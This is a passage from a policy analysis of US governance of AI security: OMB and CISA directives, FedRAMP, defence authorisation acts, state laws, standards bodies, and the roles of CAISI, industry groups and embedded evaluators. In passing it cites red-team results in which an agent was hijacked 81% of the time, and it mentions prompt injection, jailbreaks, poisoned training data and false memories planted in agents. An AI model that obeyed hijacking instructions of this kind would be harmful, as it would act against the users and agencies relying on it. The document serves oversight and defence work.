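But testing and incident response have conflicting requirements. Testers need to keep a benchmark stable long enough to compare models and keep some of its questions secret, while incident responders may have to change their advice overnight and tell as many people as possible. A fixed score that triggers a safeguard would also become outdated quickly. If a 2024 rule had allowed agents to send email when attackers hijacked them less than 15% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed with 11%, shortly before the red team hijacked it 81% of the time.

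An organisation that has to defend a system after approving it also has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to prefer tests the system passes. Separate owners make this conflict less likely, and the case for keeping them separate seems stronger the more test results determine what agencies may deploy.

Separate owners would still need a duty to exchange results. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) wants policymakers to tie incident reporting to public purposes, and better tests could be one of them. CISA could then ask for the details testers need and pass them to CAISI after removing names and personal data. American aviation has a similar arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not write the safety rules, and the Transportation Secretary must answer each recommendation it sends him within 90 days. CAISI could have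 a similar deadline for telling CISA whether it will turn a reported attack into a test.

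## When does voluntary guidance become a requirement?

Federal guidance on AI becomes a requirement when someone with legal or financial power over an organisation adopts it. OMB's memoranda and CISA's directives bind civilian agencies, and contracts pass some of the same duties on to suppliers. A company that sells nothing to the government has few federal duties on AI security, although some state laws give it a reason to follow NIST's guidance.

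### OMB's three memoranda

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 concentrates on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The benefits agency's email assistant probably wouldn't qualify while it only drafts replies, but it would if caseworkers began to reject claims on its recommendation.

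OMB gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put minimum practices in place for high-impact systems. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. OMB let agencies choose their test methods. NIST's draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, appeared nine months after OMB's memorandum, so using it is optional.

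M-25-22 has applied to new purchases since autumn 2025. It requires contracts to prohibit vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent, and to protect the agency from being locked in to one supplier.

OMB's director added M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. The memorandum, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, is mainly about political neutrality. Language models that agencies buy "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into them. The timetable is:

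- From 11 December 2025, every new solicitation or order for a language model has to include terms on these principles.
- By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.
- Agencies should change existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one.
- The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

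M-26-04 also gives agencies some evidence about security. They must request the developer's acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card, which is a summary document that often lists known risks and benchmark scores. They can ask for more, such as how the vendor uses red-teaming to look for bias, but should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

Vendors are most likely to worry about the contract term on materiality. Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The wording may also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a vendor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment.

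An OMB memorandum applies to an agency's vendors only after the agency has changed its own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its mandatory policy on M-26-04 on 8 May, eight weeks after OMB's deadline.

### CISA's directive on security updates

In section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave CISA 30 days to release Binding Operational Directives that would speed up the defence of civilian systems. CISA issued one eight days later.

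The directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), tells agencies how quickly to fix software flaws. The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

1. Can the public reach the affected system, for example over the internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

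CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, so an agency mainly has to work out which of its systems are exposed. The agency must fix the most urgent flaws within three days, according to ExecutiveGov, and can defer low-risk ones. Agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and start meeting the new timelines by 7 December.

CISA was setting very short deadlines before then. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on an order giving agencies two days to address security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

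According to CyberScoop, CISA issued the directive partly because AI is changing how quickly attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw. But the directive relies on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in particular products, so it doesn't address AI's own weaknesses. An agency has to patch a faulty program that runs its language model, but the model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions has no CVE number and therefore no deadline for fixing it.

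Agencies also don't always comply with binding directives. Under CISA's 2021 directive, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, SecurityWeek noted. Government auditors have found that agencies did not complete mandated security steps for operational technology. A coalition now wants a separate directive on operational technology, according to Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*.

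### How the directive reaches cloud suppliers

BOD 26-04 does not apply to contractors. But CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Cloud companies, including those that host AI models, face pressure mainly through their FedRAMP certification for federal use.

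Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that from 7 December 2026 every certified service would have to follow its new rules on finding, assessing and fixing vulnerabilities. It had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Most services under its older certification scheme were still scanning for vulnerabilities once a month, which FedRAMP now considers insufficient.

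A company that sells agencies a document assistant and still relies on monthly scans can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 if it adopts a corrective action plan. FedRAMP will notify all agencies about the plan and will revoke the certification after that date. An order addressed only to agencies can thus cause a private company to lose its federal cloud business within nine months.

Some of FedRAMP's rules are stricter than CISA's. A supplier must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. But when a complete fix isn't yet necessary, the supplier may instead reduce the danger, for example by taking the affected component off the internet.

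### GSA's terms and the USAi agreement

GSA has developed sample contract terms on AI transparency, which Vought planned to share with other agencies through a common repository. A sample term becomes binding only when a contracting officer puts it in a contract. Two agencies could therefore buy the same model on different terms, particularly if one buys directly from the developer and the other buys through a reseller that knows little about the model's training.

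NIST describes CAISI's role in the USAi agreement with GSA as supporting evaluation, which does not by itself give CAISI the power to keep a model off the platform. If GSA made a particular test result a condition of sale, developers that wanted to be on USAi would have to pass a test that is voluntary everywhere else.

### The defence authorisation act for 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set policy for the armed forces. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its main requirements on the security and testing of AI are:

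| Section | What the defence department must do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI security | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on how well its current practices work | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI and impose it on contractors | No date |
| 1513 | Tell Congress how far it has got with the framework | 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Finish a standard way of assessing AI models | 1 June 2027 |
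| 1533 | Assess its major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Department of Defense's policy to address prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, model extraction and other attacks. The policy must also set standards for testing and auditing. This part of the act governs the department itself.

Suppliers should pay more attention to section 1513, because Congress wrote into it each step from guidance to obligation. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) gives the text:

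1. The department writes a framework that draws as far as feasible on existing references, including NIST's SP 800 series. It has to cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft.
2. It builds the framework onto its existing schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' security.
3. It amends the defence procurement rules, or does something similar, so that contractors have to comply.
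4. The duty then falls on anyone with an agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

Contractors would have to give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems. The framework covers weights, source code and training data as well as the finished product.

The department has used contracts to make NIST guidance mandatory before. Since the end of 2017, its contracts have required companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information to follow NIST's SP 800-171, which does not bind private companies on its own. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program later added outside checks for many of those companies.

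Section 1513 may take a long time to have the same effect, because Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026) that a January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which included the line "speed wins", seemed to value speed above everything else. An analysis in Lawfare offers a little more hope for this part of the act, because cybersecurity is one area of AI safety where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree.

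The assessments under section 1533 have a different weakness because they apply only to "major" systems. These must have at least 500 users a year in the department, and systems used only for research or testing are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. It would be odd to require an assessment for a translation tool used by 5,000 clerks but not for a planning system used by 50 officers.

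Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act bans the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and other companies tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Contractors may not use these tools either, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), although the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. Section 6604 places a similar ban on DeepSeek at the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes other sections that require the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, and that require testing standards for common uses of AI in intelligence.

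### The bill for 2027

The House of Representatives passed its version of the next act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 22 July 2026. It includes a pilot programme on tools that automatically check how well the data in AI systems is protected. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but the act is not yet law.

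An earlier draft, which a House subcommittee proposed in May, went further. It included a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the defence department, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800*. It also included a framework for quickly approving and deploying new models. Negotiators often change or drop such provisions, so suppliers should check the final text before preparing for either.

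### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI doesn't bind national security systems, and CISA's directives don't apply to them. On 5 June 2026, Trump gave the agencies that run these systems separate instructions in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires the AI they adopt to operate within the law and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It also directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI.

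Two of its instructions had deadlines. The defence department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The defence department had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It must also review the directive every year.

The purchasing review may conflict with section 1533 of the defence act. Under the memorandum, the department was supposed to speed up buying by October 2026, but Congress gave it until June 2027 to decide how to assess what it buys. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone would coordinate the two efforts. If nobody does, the department could sign contracts for several generations of models before it has a standard test for them.

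### State laws that refer to NIST

State law is the most likely way for NIST's guidance to affect a private company with no federal customers. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans some uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

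A Texas company can ignore NIST's profile without breaking the law, but if something goes wrong it may lose a defence that its competitors have. A company that wants to use the defence also needs records to prove that it complied. Proving this could be difficult because NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles as suggestions, and a court would have to decide how many of them a company must follow to comply substantially.

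Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by algorithms offered a similar defence to companies that discovered and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, xAI sued to overturn it, and the Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards. The law doesn't require any particular NIST document, but the state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. A company that promises in its framework to follow NIST's draft on misuse risk may therefore make that draft binding on itself. New York has also imposed duties on frontier developers.

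### Where federal pre-emption stands

A national law could override these state laws through federal pre-emption. A president can't override them by executive order, but he can tell the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The department intervened in Colorado after Trump issued his order on a national AI policy framework.

Congress has tried to pre-empt state AI laws but has so far failed. Negotiators dropped a pre-emption provision from the defence bill shortly before it passed in 2025. In June 2026, Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. A month later, Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 defence bill could carry another attempt.

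Federal pre-emption of state AI laws could weaken NIST's influence as well as the states'. If Congress overrode the Texas law without enacting something similar, companies would lose one of their better legal reasons to follow NIST's profile.

### Bills on mandatory testing

Developers have no general federal duty to submit a model for testing before they release it. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this or to strengthen oversight of particular companies.

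| Proposal | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Require evaluation of certain models before deployment | Introduced in 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require developers of the most advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Energy Department | Introduced in 2025 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft in 2026 |
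| Senator Warner's bill | Make the NSA's review mandatory | Introduced in 2026 |
| Senate bill on defence contractors | Create reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI suppliers | Proposed in October 2026 |

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The last proposal in the table has sponsors from both parties and is narrower than the others (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It deals with models that the defence department already uses, so it would regulate the department's dealings with its suppliers, not the release of models to the public. That may make it easier to pass.

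CAISI has no statute of its own. The Commerce Secretary changed its name and mission in June 2025 without asking Congress, and a successor could do the same. In 2024 the Senate's commerce committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established CAISI's predecessor in law, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. A statute would make the centre harder to close or redirect, but it would not by itself require a developer to hand over a model.

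### Does federal purchasing power make the rules compulsory?

Some lawyers and advocates think the government hardly needs a testing law because it buys so much. They argue that suppliers won't want to give up federal contracts, and that a supplier that has paid to secure its product for one large customer will sell the same product to everyone. An article on Mondaq predicts that section 1513 will have a significant effect because defence procurement is so large. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which pushed for the provision, argues that it will give vendors a market incentive to design security in from the start.

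Good evidence supports the first half of the argument. SP 800-171 became a condition of defence work, and FedRAMP brought its deadline forward by about six months because of a directive that didn't apply to FedRAMP's suppliers. In both cases the government named the document, set a date and could refuse to do business with a company that ignored it.

Those conditions are mostly missing for AI. M-26-04 has firm dates, but Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Section 1513 will probably bring stricter checks, but it has no date. NIST's drafts on benchmarks and uplift have neither a date nor a contract clause behind them.

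The government may also need the best models more than their developers need the government. Trump has told the national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, which makes a threat to stop buying from a developer less believable. Asking for several vendors helps, since an agency with three suppliers can manage without one, but only a handful of companies make frontier models. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed contract terms, so at least one developer has been willing to resist a very large customer.

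The second half of the argument, that better security for the government will spread to other customers, is harder to support. It is plausible for model weights, because a developer that properly protects them for the defence department protects the same file for everyone. It is less likely for access controls, monitoring and filters, because a company can add these to a separate government version and keep selling the ordinary one to customers such as hospitals and small banks.

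## How are federal standards coordinated with industry?

Federal agencies leave most standard-setting to the private sector and take part as one contributor among many. A 1995 law requires them to use standards from private consensus bodies where they can. NIST tries to speed up those bodies' work with drafts and research, and companies also write guidance, much of it based on NIST's. So far, industry's guidance on attacks against AI agents has come out sooner than NIST's. Neither of the two AI drafts NIST is preparing for standards bodies has become a standard yet.

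### The legal preference for private standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. The Act's definition of technical standards covers management practices as well as product specifications, so it can extend to how a company runs its AI programme. An agency may use other standards if the private ones would conflict with the law or be impractical. The head of the agency must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, which reports these explanations to Congress every year.

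Circular A-119 is OMB's guidance to agencies on applying the act. In its revision of the circular, OMB (2016) kept a strong preference for consensus standards over ones that only the government uses. An agency can still reject a consensus standard that would serve its purpose less well than an alternative. Partly with emerging technologies in mind, OMB also lets agencies choose private standards that didn't go through a full consensus process. ASTM, itself a standards body, says agencies should check whether the process behind a standard was open and balanced, and whether its developer keeps it up to date.

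Trade law is another reason for the preference, because it bars agencies from using standards to create unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce. A rule that exists only in the United States is more likely to create such obstacles than an international one.

NIST's catalogue of security controls is in a sense an exception, because Congress gave NIST the job of writing security standards for civilian agencies in a separate statute. For AI, NIST also had little to adopt at first, since it finished its AI Risk Management Framework eleven months before the main international standard on managing AI appeared.

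### How ISO/IEC 42001 became a standard

That international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023. ISO and the IEC are international organisations whose members represent countries, and they handle AI through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. A standard goes through roughly these steps:

1. A member proposes a project, and the participating countries vote on whether to start it.
2. Experts from those countries write a draft and revise it in response to comments.
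3. The countries vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. ISO and the IEC publish the final text and review it at least every five years.

Consensus in this process means that no important group keeps up its opposition. It doesn't mean that everyone agrees.

The United States has one vote on international AI standards. INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, decides how to cast it. NIST staff sit on the committee alongside companies, so NIST has to persuade the committee first, and the committee then has to persuade other countries.

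ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system in which an organisation sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audits itself and corrects what it finds. This is close to the Govern function in NIST's framework. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against the ISO standard, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework. Organisations can get NIST's framework for free but have to buy the ISO standard.

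An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is decent evidence that a software vendor has a process for finding and handling risks, but the standard doesn't require a model to reach any particular score. A hospital that asked a vendor for the certificate would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the vendor's product gives nurses correct drug advice.

### Zero drafts

People who deal with AI standards have repeatedly told NIST that the standards take too long and that the process leaves out much of the expertise it needs. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to address both complaints. It picks a topic, publishes an outline and then a full draft, and takes comments at each stage, including from people who would never join a standards committee. It then submits the result, a "zero draft", to a standards body. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the body can then start from a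 well-developed text. NIST proposed four topics and chose two, public documentation and testing.

The first full draft is Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, numbered NIST AI 300-1. It gives developers templates for describing their datasets and models to the public. The draft uses "shall" for what a document must contain before its publisher can claim to follow the standard, but these requirements are not legal duties. The draft also covers trade-offs. For example, detailed test results help buyers decide whether a model suits their purpose, but may also help an attacker.

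Comments closed on 16 September 2026. NIST plans to send the final version to INCITS/AI. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it to SC 42, and SC 42 would have to accept it.

Amironesei and Dunietz left out whole AI systems, including the filters that many developers put around a model. They consider the practice of documenting systems too immature to standardise, and found no principled way to include only some components. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of the most serious risks come from how the parts interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The Center had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to at least name system documentation as future work.

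The objection is a good one for security. In the earlier example of the bank's document assistant, the danger came from an account that could open every file, and no description of the model would include that account. But starting with models and datasets is defensible, because a committee that had to agree on how to describe every possible system might take years longer.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called NIST's role in bringing government and industry together essential to American leadership in AI.

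NIST gives up control when it hands over a draft. In an earlier outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets and AI models* (2025), NIST expected no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. By July 2026 it expected to "contribute heavily", though still as one participant among many. If SC 42 rewrote the draft, the 1995 act would in principle direct agencies to the committee's version rather than NIST's own.

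The second zero draft, on testing, is further behind. In July 2025 NIST published an outline for a general framework that leaves out specific test methods, and a year later it had published nothing further on it. The project was meant to save time, but after sixteen months NIST had produced one full draft and one outline, so any time savings will have to come later, inside the standards bodies.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

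CAISI launched a broader effort on agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides it into support for industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on how agents identify themselves. The National Science Foundation funds some of the work on open-source protocols.

The initiative began with consultations on agent security and on identity, and with sessions for particular sectors. NIST also held a workshop on classifying the tools that agents use. Two blog posts on identity followed, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

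In March NIST listed guidelines on agent security as "upcoming". NIST's list of CAISI's announcements, which runs to late November, includes neither those guidelines nor any standard for agents.

Companies had already widely adopted the Model Context Protocol, without waiting for federal standards, when the NSA warned about its weaknesses in May. A later standard can correct those weaknesses, but by then many businesses will have built products around the original protocol.

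### Research agreements

CAISI also works with outside organisations under formal agreements, which NIST set out in March 2026.

| Agreement | What CAISI gets | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Early access to models, and permission to attempt jailbreaks that the terms of service forbid | Frontier developers, UK AISI, GSA |
| Research or data agreement | Private benchmarks, and company data on how the use of AI is spreading | METR, Scale AI, RAND, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon and others |
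| AI Consortium agreement | Wider cooperation on research | More than 290 organisations |

In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without revealing it. The two want to test AI systems while keeping the model, the test questions or the underlying data secret, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Usually either the developer has to trust the tester with its model or the tester has to trust the developer with its questions. CAISI has announced aims for this work but no results.

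OpenMined has shown elsewhere that outside groups can test a company's model without either side revealing its material to the other. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a group that works on auditing AI. Google's model and the testers' unpublished questions went into an enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose contents other users of the machine can't read. The testers never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the questions or the answers.

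OpenMined doesn't list CAISI among the participants. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the testers still had to trust that the enclaves' isolation worked on hardware owned by the company whose model they were testing. The method would still suit NIST's programme of tests on sealed data, because a developer may be unwilling to send its best model to a government server.

The agreement with Scale AI is older and has produced more. In February 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute chose the company as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, and the two planned to open testing to companies of all sizes, as FedScoop reported. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later and covers chemistry, a subject the government chose. Scale's policy head told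 FedScoop that the company could repeat the process in any field officials care about, but he couldn't discuss its other work with the centre.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and members use it to exchange sensitive information. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the forum's talk at the May workshop, lists what they share:

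- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to get into a developer's systems
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

The forum's categories overlap with CISA's playbook for attacks on AI but are broader, since a dangerous capability can exist without an attack. They are also narrower in one way, because none clearly covers control incidents, the main concern of the October practices by NIST, NSA and CISA. The forum gave its talk before the summer's incidents, so it may have changed its categories since.

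The agencies made notifying the government one of their ten practices, but the forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It warned officials against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

The first warning is fair, because companies will stop giving casual tips if they expect a tip to start a legal process. The second is weaker, because CISA already lets companies send an incomplete report and add to it later, so a short deadline for the first notice needn't cut the analysis short.

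### The Coalition for Secure AI's incident framework

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is probably the clearest case of industry building on a federal document. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards body OASIS. The framework takes the stages of incident response from NIST's SP 800-61 and explains what each means for AI. For instance, a company encrypts saved copies of its model under Protect. It might replace a compromised model with an earlier safe version under Respond, and it might retrain from data it trusts under Recover.

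CoSAI adds detail that NIST deliberately left out. Its sample playbooks cover attacks such as poisoning training data, prompt injection and planting false memories in an agent. A table shows who carries out each task and who is accountable for it. For example, when a company has to take a model offline, the engineers do it and the incident commander is accountable. The playbooks follow a machine-readable OASIS format, which could let security software carry out some of the steps.

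CoSAI says its framework follows the current revision of SP 800-61, but the framework's detailed workflow keeps the four phases that NIST dropped in that revision.

CoSAI also defines incidents more broadly than CISA's federal playbook, which covers only security. CoSAI includes biased decisions, unexplainable decisions and deepfakes. A bank using both documents would log a lending model's unfair treatment of women as an incident only under CoSAI's definition. The broader definition makes sense inside a company, where the same team may have to switch off the model whether the problem is bias or security.

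### OWASP's lists

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, is known for short ranked lists of common weaknesses. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2025 edition of its list for applications built on language models. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025.

These lists are less thorough than NIST's catalogue but much easier to use. A small software firm can read ten ranked entries in an afternoon, which it couldn't do with SP 800-53 or the long, unranked joint guidance on agents. The lists' advice is mostly compatible with the federal guidance. OWASP's entry on "excessive agency", for example, describes the problem that NIST's least-privilege control addresses. OWASP's entry on "improper output handling" covers the flaw in MathGPT, an application that ran whatever code a language model wrote for it.

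A ranking of risks for applications in general can still mislead a particular firm. For example, a company whose model processes only the company's own sensor data has little reason to address prompt injection first.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, the day before the federal practices on agent incidents came out, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

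These arrangements go further than the federal practices, which only recommend independent auditors. They would also make more information public than CAISI's confidential testing agreements do. An evaluator who works on site at a company can see how it makes decisions, which testing a finished model would not reveal.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but METR can't order Anthropic to change and stays only with the company's permission. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order changes, and the bank can't remove them. METR also works inside both companies and has a research agreement with CAISI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect all of them at once.

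### The case for industry leadership

Companies have unreleased models, usage logs and engineering knowledge that officials lack, and a rule written without that information may be impossible to follow or easy to get around. However, companies also miss flaws in their own systems. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart access to their systems. The two agencies found security problems, and both companies then published accounts of the improvements they made, according to NIST.

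Some industry groups produce AI security guidance faster than NIST does. CoSAI published its playbooks six months after NIST revised SP 800-61, while NIST is still settling the scope of its own AI update. OWASP had a list for AI agents before NIST had drafted a control overlay for them. Formal consensus bodies, however, are slow, which is why NIST started writing zero drafts.

International use may be the strongest argument for ISO standards over federal ones. A company that sells in thirty countries would rather follow one ISO standard than thirty national ones, and foreign governments are more likely to accept a standard they voted on than one written by the US government. But governments can also use technical standards to keep out foreign products, as Lane (2026) notes in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, so an international standard does not guarantee open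 trade.

### The case against it

Developers who help write a standard have a conflict of interest because they will later have to meet it. They have good reason to support common vocabulary and document templates, which save them money, and less reason to support firm thresholds or short reporting deadlines. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about deadlines may be sincere, but its members would give the same warning if they only wanted more time.

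Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Scale sells testing services, so it gains if governments rely on outside testers. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale four months after the agreement with the institute. This doesn't show that DualChem is biased, but CAISI should explain how it limits an evaluator's role in testing models from a developer that partly owns it.

Industry participation is uneven. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft describes working with government institutes, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons, a non-profit that makes safety benchmarks. Few organisations can send staff to so many groups. A rural hospital that only uses AI probably can't send anyone, although the standards will affect it. NIST's zero drafts help because organisations can contribute by email or in a listening session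 without joining a committee, but the later negotiations in INCITS/AI and SC 42 still favour those who can attend for years.

Public disclosure is weak. The forum's exchanges are private, so universities and small developers learn about a new jailbreak from them only if a member chooses to publish it. An ISO auditor reports to the company that pays for the audit. OpenAI and Anthropic keep some control over what their embedded evaluators publish. Some secrecy is necessary, but it means the public has to trust much of this work without being able to check it.

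The government is not especially open here either, since it still withholds its framework for reviewing frontier models. A federal takeover of standard-setting would reduce the first two problems more reliably than the third.

Industry seems best placed to lead on shared terms, document formats and response playbooks, because companies benefit from getting them right. The case for industry leadership is much weaker for setting safety thresholds or deciding when victims must be told about an incident, because lax rules in these areas mainly harm people outside the companies.

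### Does a standard achieve anything?

Most standards bodies don't track the effects of a standard once they finish it, according to a NIST finding quoted in an early version of economist Julia Lane's proposal, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024). NIST's outside advisory committee had asked the agency that year to develop a way of measuring these effects.

Lane's final report, which NIST published in January 2026, proposes starting the evaluation of a standard with a "theory of change". This is a written account of what goes into the standard, what comes out, and how that should lead to a goal such as more innovation or less harm. Evaluators would involve the people affected, choose measures and collect figures before the standard takes effect. They would then compare organisations that use it with similar ones that don't.

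The last step is the hardest, because firms that help write a standard or adopt it early tend to differ from the rest. Suppose someone wants to know whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces security incidents, and finds that certified firms average 8 a year and uncertified firms 18. If the same two groups averaged 10 and 20 before any were certified, the gap already existed because the more careful firms were the ones that got certified. Both groups improved by 2, so the standard made no measurable difference.

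Even this comparison could fail. A firm may adopt several standards at once, so the evaluator can't easily tell which one helped. Incident counts may also mislead, since a certified firm might monitor its systems better and therefore record more incidents while suffering fewer. Results from one industry, such as banking, may not hold in another, such as farming.

A full evaluation can be expensive, though Lane points out that using existing data keeps costs down. For comparison, she cites a federal task force that wanted $5 million a year for an outside evaluation of a proposed $2.6 billion, six-year programme of AI research resources. That is about 1% of the programme's budget.

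Lane calls her report a sketch and illustrates it with standards for matching records that refer to the same person or company. She reports no results from a real standard, and no published evaluation seems to have used her approach yet. NIST could begin with its own zero drafts. To have a baseline, it would have to record how companies document their models before SC 42 publishes a standard.
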